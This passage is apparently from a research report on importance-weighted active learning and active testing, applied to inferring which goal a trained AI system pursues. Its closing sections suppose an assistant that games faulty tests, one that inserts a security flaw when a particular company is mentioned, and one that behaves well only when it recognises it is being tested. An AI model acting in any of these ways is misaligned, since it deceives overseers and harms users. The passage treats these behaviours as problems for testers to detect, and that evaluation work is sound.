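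The intervals in all these experiments rely on a normal approximation, which needs enough data to be accurate. Azuma's inequality, which is used to prove IWAL's guarantee, would avoid the approximation, but its intervals would be far too wide here. Wu, Nair and Candès calculate that with 1,200 questions and a random share of 5%, it would give an accuracy estimate a margin of ±157 percentage points.

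## Correcting the bias in neural networks, where it can make the model worse

Every cutoff on the four groups makes some mistakes, and importance weights can correct the choice between cutoffs by setting how much each mistake counts. A neural network may be flexible enough to fit every label it has, which would leave no mistakes for the weights to act on. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) found that the same correction improved a straight-line fit but made a neural network slightly worse.

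### Weights for a shrinking pool

IWAL decides at random, separately for each input in a stream, whether to request its label. Most applications instead start with a fixed pool of N inputs, from which the learner draws M, one at a time and without replacement. The probability q that the m-th draw picks a particular input can depend on all the earlier labels, and these probabilities sum to 1 over the inputs still in the pool.

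The obvious weight is 1/(Nq), where N is the initial size of the pool and q is the probability of drawing the input. For the first draw, the loss times this weight is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool. For later draws the estimate is too low on average, because inputs already drawn have left the pool and their losses are missing from it. Drawing with replacement would avoid this, but the learner would then use some draws on inputs it has already labeled.

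Farquhar and colleagues put the missing losses back. From the m-th draw they form an estimate that adds the weighted loss to the losses of all earlier draws divided by N. The average of these M estimates is the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE ("risk" means expected loss). PURE is unbiased, but it gives early draws more weight than late ones even when the learner samples uniformly. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, combines the same M estimates in different proportions, so that the weight averages 1 at every draw:

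LURE = (1/M) Σ vₘ · lossₘ, where vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Under uniform sampling, each of the N − m + 1 remaining inputs has probability q = 1/(N − m + 1). The last bracket is then zero, so every weight is 1. The table shows this for two uniform draws from a pool of four.

| Draw | q | Weight 1/(Nq) | PURE weight | LURE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
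| Second | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose a model is wrong about one of the four inputs, so its error is 25%. An active rule picks that input with probability 0.7 on the first draw and each of the others with probability 0.1, then draws a second input from the remaining three in the same proportions. LURE estimates the error as 28.6% if the mistake comes up first (70% of runs), 21.4% if it comes up second (23.3%) and zero if it doesn't come up (6.7%). The average over runs is exactly 25%. The unweighted share of mistakes averages 47%, and the estimate with weights 1/(Nq) averages 16%.

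LURE is consistent if N/M stays fixed above 1 as N and M grow, the average squared loss is finite, and every remaining input has a selection probability q of at least β/N at every draw, for some constant β > 0. Reserving 10% of draws for uniform sampling guarantees β = 0.1.

If some inputs can never be selected, the estimate is too low by their total loss divided by N. In the four-group example, if the selection rule never picked the small plus group, the worse cutoff, w, would have an estimated error of zero instead of 5%, so the weighted learner would choose it.

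The weights can also make an estimate less noisy. If the learner drew each input with probability proportional to its loss, LURE would give the exact average loss over the pool after any number of draws. This requires knowing the labels, but a rule that comes close gives small weights to inputs with large losses, which evens out the weighted losses.

### The same correction on a line and on a network

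The linear regression used a pool of 101 points from a curve, five of them in a small cluster away from the rest. The selection rule favored points far from those already labeled, so it picked the small cluster too often, and a line fitted without weights bent toward it. With either PURE or LURE, the line came close to the one fitted to all 101 labels, even when the learner had labeled only a few points, and the test loss fell. Both weightings helped even though the selection rule was poor and their estimates varied more from run to run than the unweighted one. A second rule, which picked the most distant point 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, gave similar results.

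The model was a Bayesian convolutional network with about 80,000 parameters, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. It classified handwritten digits from MNIST. Farquhar and colleagues made the task harder by assigning random labels to 10% of the training images and making zeros 100 times as common as nines. The learner started with ten random images and added one at a time, favoring images for which plausible parameter settings gave different predictions.

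They first trained a network on 1,000 images, kept it fixed and estimated its loss from actively chosen test images. The unweighted average overestimated the loss because the rule picked hard images. PURE and LURE removed this bias, and their estimates varied no more than the unweighted ones. On FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the bias was already small and all the estimates were noisy.

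Next they trained networks on the same actively chosen images, with and without the weights. The weighted networks had a slightly higher test loss and a somewhat larger drop in accuracy. Weighting gave similar or slightly worse results on FashionMNIST, on a balanced version of MNIST and with another kind of Bayesian network. So on the digits, an objective that was unbiased and no noisier produced a worse model.

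### Do two biases cancel?

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias. A trained network fits its training data better than new data, so its training loss understates its true loss. They call the difference overfitting bias and measure it as the true loss minus the LURE estimate on the training data. Active selection biases the training loss in the opposite direction, because the chosen inputs are harder than typical ones.

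Suppose a network has a true loss of 0.50 but a loss of 0.30 on random training data, because it has overfitted. If active learning selects harder inputs and this raises the training loss by 0.15, the unweighted training loss is 0.45. Importance weighting removes only the effect of selection, so it brings the estimate back to 0.30, which is further from the true loss.

The measured sizes of the two biases fit this account. In the linear regression, overfitting bias was small compared with the bias from active selection, and correcting the selection bias helped. On MNIST the two biases were about the same size and had opposite signs. On FashionMNIST overfitting bias was much larger, so removing the selection bias could make little difference. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that active selection acts as improvised regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.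 This would help explain why active learning has worked for neural networks without correction. Of 15 highly cited papers in the area, they found that two mentioned the selection bias and none corrected it.

However, the cancellation concerns the estimated loss of a single network, while training depends on how the loss compares across parameter settings. If active selection added 0.15 to the loss under every setting, the same setting would still have the lowest loss. The measurements show that the two biases have suitable sizes and signs to cancel, but not that their cancellation made the unweighted networks better.

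Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested the explanation that overfitting makes the correction useless, using a network that should overfit less. A depth uncertainty network keeps a probability for each possible number of layers, so it can favor shallow, simple versions of itself when it has few labels and deeper ones as it gets more. If the explanation is right, the correction should help this network.

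On nine regression datasets, with 40 runs each, training with LURE left test performance essentially unchanged, even though LURE removed the bias when Murray and colleagues evaluated a fixed network, and the depth uncertainty networks overfitted less than a standard Bayesian alternative. The paper is inconsistent about which bias was larger, which makes the test less decisive. According to the introduction, the selection bias was larger than the overfitting bias, but in the section that measures overfitting, the overfitting bias was larger on the datasets shown. If the overfitting bias was larger, the original account doesn't predict an improvement. The same team's *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021) adds that these networks overfitted less mainly on the datasets where they also predicted better than the alternative.

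Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation. Unequal weights make the trained model vary more from run to run, and for a flexible model this extra variance may offset the benefit of lower bias. A linear model has few parameters, so a few labels determine it well and the weights add little variance. They also object that variance always adds to expected error and can't cancel a bias.

The MNIST results count somewhat against this, since the weighted estimates there were no noisier than the unweighted ones. But those estimates were for a fixed network, and the variance of a trained network may behave differently. Neither explanation is well established. In both papers, LURE reliably corrected the estimated loss of a fixed network but didn't improve a trained one.

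### Weights that fade during training

Weights can also lose their effect on a network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weighting the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs labeled more test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of images labeled as dogs. Networks trained with different weights agreed about as much as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

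The reason is that the networks could fit all their training labels, so, unlike a cutoff on the four groups, they had no training mistakes left to trade off.

Many boundaries fit the training data perfectly when the classes can be separated. Gradient descent on a linear model with the usual cross-entropy loss approaches the one with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest training points. Giving a point a weight of 256 is like including 256 copies of it, and copies don't move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of how the effect of the weights fades in deep networks.

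Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they randomly flipped 5% of the labels, since the network could fit the flipped labels too. They also found it when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights on BERT took more than 100 passes to settle, while people normally fine-tune it for three or four. Weights may therefore still matter in ordinary fine-tuning, but how much depends on when training stops.

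L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserves part of the effect of importance weighting because it stops the network from pushing its scores ever higher on points it already gets right. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not preserve the effect. The strength of the L2 penalty then influences how much the importance weights matter, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose it for that purpose.

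Removing examples from one class changed the predictions, and reweighting the loss didn't undo the change. So in active learning, the choice of inputs can change a network in lasting ways that importance weights don't correct. Throwing away over-represented examples might work better, but it wastes labels the learner has already obtained.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that importance weights lose their effect because of the loss function, rather than the flexibility of the model. Let z be the margin by which a model gets a point right. Under cross-entropy, the loss for large z shrinks like e^(−z), so multiplying it by a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering z by ln 256, or about 5.5. As training pushes the margins into the hundreds, a shift of 5.5 stops mattering. If the loss shrinks like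 1/z instead, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing z by 256, which matters however large the margins are.

They proved that for linear models trained with such a loss, the final boundary depends on the weights. In one setting with unequal classes, the widest-margin boundary has an error rate of at least one in eight, while the new loss brings the error close to zero with enough data. The weight that achieves this for the rare class is roughly the cube of the class ratio, or about 1,000 instead of the unbiased 10 when the other class is ten times as common. In experiments with neural networks on two image datasets, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Weighting can therefore work in flexible models, but the best weights may not be the unbiased ones.

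Recent work mostly refines this account. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the fading on toy data and images. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) uses a simplified model to explain why weights have an effect early in training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a case where weighting the loss remains useful because only the network's last layer is retrained and that layer has too few parameters to fit every label.

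For large language models, the evidence concerns a different kind of weighting. *DataFlex* (2026) describes methods that improve training by giving larger weights to examples with a higher loss. LURE tends to do the opposite, since an active learner picks hard examples more often and LURE then gives them smaller weights. The methods in *DataFlex* deliberately emphasize some examples, so their success is little evidence of whether correcting for active selection would help.

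### Evaluating a fixed model

None of these problems arises when the model is already trained. The importance weights don't change its predictions, and it can't overfit test labels that it never trains on. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend LURE for evaluation, even where they wouldn't use it for training. A tester with a written list of candidate goals also avoids these problems, because each goal's predictions are fixed before the queries begin. But a tester who trains a network on the answers to predict what the system will do can still run into them.

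*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to measuring a model's loss with few labels. A second model, the surrogate, estimates the probability of each possible label for every input in the pool. The tester combines these estimates with the target model's predictions to get each input's expected loss, and draws inputs with probability proportional to it. LURE then corrects for the bias this selection introduces. The original method retrains the surrogate as labels come in.

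Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, avoided it by giving a language model a few labeled examples in its prompt and using it as a fixed surrogate. They evaluated the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, using up to 400 labels. Their method reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random testing. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, 100 chosen labels give about the same error as 147 random ones.

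The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for the model ten times its size. The tester could also select inputs without the target model's predictions, by picking those the surrogate was uncertain about. On the harder benchmark MMLU, active testing still beat random testing in most cases.

Wrong labels caused one failure, in which the large surrogate did poorly at evaluating the large target model on a collection of movie reviews. Where both models are confident and agree, the expected loss is tiny, so the tester rarely draws the input. If it draws such an input and the label is wrong, the recorded loss is large and also gets a large weight. Of the 45 reviews with the highest target model loss, 75% had wrong labels. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem. A tester of goals faces a similar risk if the record of what the system did is sometimes wrong.

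Active testing can also do worse than random testing when the labels are right. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four regression datasets and two image collections, with 500 labels and 1,000 runs each. On both image collections, random sampling had a lower error than LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes a related weakness in which bad weights from early draws stay in the estimate after the surrogate has improved.

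That paper's alternative drops the weights and averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. This estimate can be accurate with very few labels, but any systematic error in the surrogate biases it directly. Berrada and colleagues found it less reliable than LURE when they used low-compute surrogates.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues keep the weights but, as in active inference, use a model's predictions for every input to reduce the variance. They subtract from each true loss a fixed multiple of the amount by which the predicted loss exceeds its average over the pool. These amounts sum to zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased. On all six datasets, the method was more accurate than LURE and at least as accurate as random sampling. The method's confidence intervals reached the intended 90% coverage, although this coverage is guaranteed only as the number of labels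 grows.

Written answers from language models have been harder to evaluate with LURE. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted it to such answers, testing models that included some from the Qwen-3.5 and GPT-5.4 series. With 100 labels, it did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. A better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty, based on whether ten of its answers agreed in meaning, didn't help. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the target model, so those questions were rarely sampled and had large weights when they were.

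Their own method uses the surrogate only to sort questions into five groups by uncertainty. It draws more questions from groups where the surrogate's answers vary, samples uniformly within each group, and multiplies each group's average loss by its share of the pool. With 70 labels, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, and it needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision. Apart from rounding, the formula for dividing labels among the groups makes a question in the most heavily sampled group at most 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as one in the least sampled group, so a mistaken surrogate can't produce very large weights.

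## Testing which goal a trained system pursues when every listed goal is wrong

A tester with a written list of goals can score all of them on the same observations, but must still choose which situations to observe the system in. In the closest published work, people, simulated people or other models answer questions, and their answers are used to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

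### Choosing questions about a reward

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) studies designers whose reward function works in training but leaves out something that matters later. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight in training, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. With this method, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favorite, but her choice shows how she weighs price against flying overnight.

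Mindermann and colleagues used a learner that kept a probability for each of a million candidate reward functions and picked each question to be as informative as possible about them. They simulated the designer's answers to 20 questions and tested the inferred reward in new environments. Questions picked this way did substantially better than random ones. The advantage grew over time, probably because a random question rarely addresses the little uncertainty that remains.

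In one experiment, the true reward included products of features, but the learner considered only weighted sums, so no candidate was right. The learner became confident in a reward that did badly in new environments, much like the Bayesian learner that became certain of the worse cutoff. The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from choosing the questions, since having only wrong candidates can also mislead a learner that asks at random.

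Villin, Freihaut and colleagues came closer to goal testing in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their learner chooses the environment in which an expert acts. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one that should reveal the most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. One test used 100 mazes with three goal squares of different value. After 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the initial cycle did as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100.

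The learner often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. When such a maze was open, the expert moved at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same. A test situation can therefore reveal something about a system's goal even if the system can't achieve it there.

The advantage of choosing depended on the training environments. Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. When some of the training environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual, choosing among them reduced this loss by about a third compared with taking them in turn. When they all differed from each other to a similar degree, choosing reduced the loss by only a tenth. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that chosen queries also did substantially better than random ones in Lunar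 Lander, a simulated landing task.

More demonstrations can't remove every error. Villin and colleagues proved a bound with two terms for the loss in a new environment. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second does not shrink, because it comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behavior in any of the available environments. The proof assumes that a single reward, a weighted sum of known features, applies in every environment. A system with different motivations in different contexts would violate this assumption.

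### Comparisons with random selection in language models

Random selection is harder to beat when the task is to learn which of two language-model answers a judge prefers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated answers with 30 models, used another language model as the judge, and varied the rule for choosing which two answers to compare. They trained a reward model, which predicts the judge's preferences, and separately fine-tuned a language model on the same comparisons. The table gives the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model.

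| Answers chosen for comparison | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two answers that might each be the best (DTS) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Likely best answer and its strongest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| Likely best and likely worst answer (DRTS) | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |

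Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for fine-tuned models as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than choosing at random for the reward model, and worse for the fine-tuned one. The two rules that clearly beat random selection favored comparisons with large differences in quality. A tester who always queries the most uncertain situation may therefore do no better than one who queries at random.

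*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared random and active selection while training four language models directly on comparisons of their own answers. The active rule picked prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in estimated reward. It increased how often the judge preferred the trained model by little or nothing, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection. It did prevent some failures in one weak model, Gemma-2B. With one judge, random selection lowered that model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

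Mindermann and colleagues simulated answers with the same formula that their learner assumed, and the expert in the maze experiments also behaved as the learner assumed. A language model's judge might not fit the learner's assumptions as well. That may be one reason for the weaker results, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Theoretical guarantees often depend on the learner's assumptions being correct too. For example, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove that their method needs close to the fewest possible labels in "a realizable setting".

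A misleading starting belief can waste queries too. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a robot arm that first learns from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some features of the task, such as the distance to a person. The standard active learner keeps the false beliefs it formed about those features and must use its early queries to correct them. Their method instead makes the learner uncertain about the features the teacher seemed to have neglected. Averaged over 20 setups, this improved the reward score by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten.

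### From a goal to predicted actions

A tester also needs a behavior model, which turns a goal into predicted actions. The simplest assumes the system always takes the best action for its goal. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes better actions are exponentially more likely. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes what a learner with unlimited data infers if its behavior model is wrong.

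They proved that the always-optimal model tolerates no error. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward still leads to the right optimal behavior if the real system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But neither model tolerates a wrong account of how actions change the environment or a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

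Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount rate can leave the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one, because some parts of a reward cancel out at one discount rate and not at another. Suppose entering a certain room gives a reward of 990 and leaving it one step later gives a penalty of 1,000. At a discount rate of 0.99, the penalty counts as 990 at the time of entry, so the visit gains nothing. At 0.98, it counts as only 980, so each visit gains 10. If all other rewards are around 1, a system with a discount rate of 0.98 will keep returning to the room, while one with a rate of 0.99 will ignore the room's reward and penalty.

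These worst cases range over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set may exclude them, provided that it still contains the true reward. A short list of goals is very narrow, but a tester with the wrong behavior model may still reject the right goal because the model predicts the wrong actions. As a precaution, the tester can list each goal several times with different behavior models. Ten goals with three discount rates each make 30 hypotheses, which adds little to the number of queries because the bounds for importance-weighted learning grow only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

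### What the best listed goal is

The studies above don't examine how to test a list of goals that omits the true one. This section extends their classification results to that problem by inference, treating each goal, together with a behavior model, as a fixed rule that predicts an action in every situation.

On that reading, consistency guarantees that with enough queries the tester finds the listed goal that best predicts the system's behavior on a stated distribution of situations. That goal need not be the system's true goal, and it may predict poorly on another distribution.

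Suppose a tester has two candidate goals for a coding assistant, "do what the user asked" and "make the tests pass". When the tests contain mistakes, the two goals often call for different actions.

| | Sound tests | Faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, "do what the user asked" | 97% | 40% |
| Correct predictions, "make the tests pass" | 93% | 60% |

If faulty tests make up 10% of the situations, the user goal predicts 91.3% of the behavior and the test goal 89.7%, so a consistent method returns the user goal. If faulty tests make up more than a sixth of the situations, the test goal predicts better. Neither goal fully describes the assistant, and which one the method returns depends on the share of faulty tests the tester chose before observing any behavior.

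Better queries don't reduce the error of the best listed goal. In the coding example, the user goal would be wrong about 8.7% of the situations even after a million queries.

As with A² and DHM, a tester looking for the best listed goal needs to query only where the candidates disagree, and should be slow to rule a goal out. Mistakes in the record are another reason to be slow. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that methods which narrow down the possible rewards are highly vulnerable to false answers unless they allow for errors.

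### Whether any listed goal is good enough

Suppose every listed goal predicts ordinary, working code for requests that mention a certain company, but the assistant adds a security flaw to that code. A rule that queries only where the goals disagree can still rank them correctly, but it will never reveal the flaw because it never tests those requests.

Rules based on information can have the same problem. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparisons with a nearly certain outcome contribute little information. But the learner calculates that certainty from its own model. If every candidate goal confidently predicts the same wrong action in a situation, the situation looks uninformative, even though observing the system there would be the tester's most useful observation.

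Focusing on a suspected weakness can also leave other errors in place. In some of Merker and colleagues' simulations, the robot told the person to consider only the neglected features when answering. When only one feature was neglected, the robot's reward improved at first and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

To find out whether any listed goal is good enough, the tester needs queries from across the whole distribution, including situations where the answer seems obvious. Random draws are the simplest way to get them, and they also give a direct estimate of each goal's error rate. If the best goal is wrong in about 6% of situations, 150 random queries will turn up nine mistakes on average, and the estimate will usually be within about four percentage points of the true rate.

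### Dividing 300 queries

Suppose that in 2% of situations the listed goals all predict the same behavior and the system does something else. The tester can make 300 queries. One random query misses this behavior with probability 0.98, so n independent ones all miss it with probability 0.98ⁿ. That probability is 55% if 30 of the 300 queries are random and 5% if 150 are.

The tester uses the remaining queries to choose between goals. Suppose the two leading goals disagree on 10% of situations, and the better one is right in 60% of those. The tester draws the adaptive queries at random from the disputed situations and prefers the goal that is right more often there. Random queries that land in disputed situations also count toward this comparison.

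| Random queries | Adaptive queries | Chance of choosing the worse goal | Chance of missing the surprising behavior | Upper limit on its rate if none turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | under 0.1% | 100% | no limit |
| 30 | 270 | under 0.1% | 55% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 240 | under 0.1% | 30% | 4.9% |
| 150 | 150 | 0.4% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 14% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The upper limits in the last column are at 95% confidence. If the true rate of surprises is r, the chance of seeing none in n random queries is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the upper limit on r is roughly 3/n.

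In this example, using half the budget for random queries does little harm. The adaptive queries show which goal is better long before the 270th, while 30 random queries are far too few to answer the other question. The choice is harder when the goals are closer. If the better goal were right in only 55% of the disputed situations, the tester would choose the worse one about 5% of the time with 30 random queries and 10% with 150. That mistake would lower predictive accuracy by only one percentage point, whereas the surprising behavior affects two percent of situations and may be much more serious than an ordinary wrong prediction.

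The tester can slightly lower the chance of missing the behavior by drawing the random queries only from situations where the goals agree, since the adaptive queries already cover the rest. With 150 random queries, the chance falls from 5% to 3.4%. It falls further when the goals disagree more often, and would be 0.2% if they disagreed in half of all situations.

A single surprise shows that the list of goals fails somewhere, but gives little information about how often it fails. One surprise in 150 random queries is consistent with any rate from about 0.02% to 3.7%. The tester can then look for similar situations and add a goal that explains them. The old weighted data can be used to score the new goal, excluding the observations that suggested it.

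Random queries are a poor way to rule out very rare behavior. Limiting its possible rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries without a surprise, and limiting it to one in a million takes about three million. If the tester suspects a particular trigger, testing it directly takes far fewer queries, but a clean result applies only to that trigger.

### When these numbers don't hold

The calculation assumes the tester can draw situations from the distribution the system will meet in use. If the surprising behavior affects 2% of real situations but only 0.5% of the test situations, 150 random queries have a 47% chance of missing it instead of 5%. If its trigger never occurs in the test situations, more queries won't reveal it. Mindermann and colleagues describe a similar limit: their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment.

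The draws must also be independent. Test suites often contain many variants of a few templates. If 150 queries come from 15 templates and the system behaves the same way on all ten variants of each, the tester has effectively made only 15 draws. The chance of missing the behavior is 74%, and the upper limit after a clean result is about 18% instead of 2%.

Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Suppose it recognizes half of the tests, regardless of the situation, and does what the listed goals predict in those tests. The surprising behavior then appears in only 1% of random queries, and a set of 150 would miss it 22% of the time. If the system recognizes every test, the tester may see no surprises. The limit of 3/n would then be correct for the system's behavior under test but would not apply to its behavior in use.
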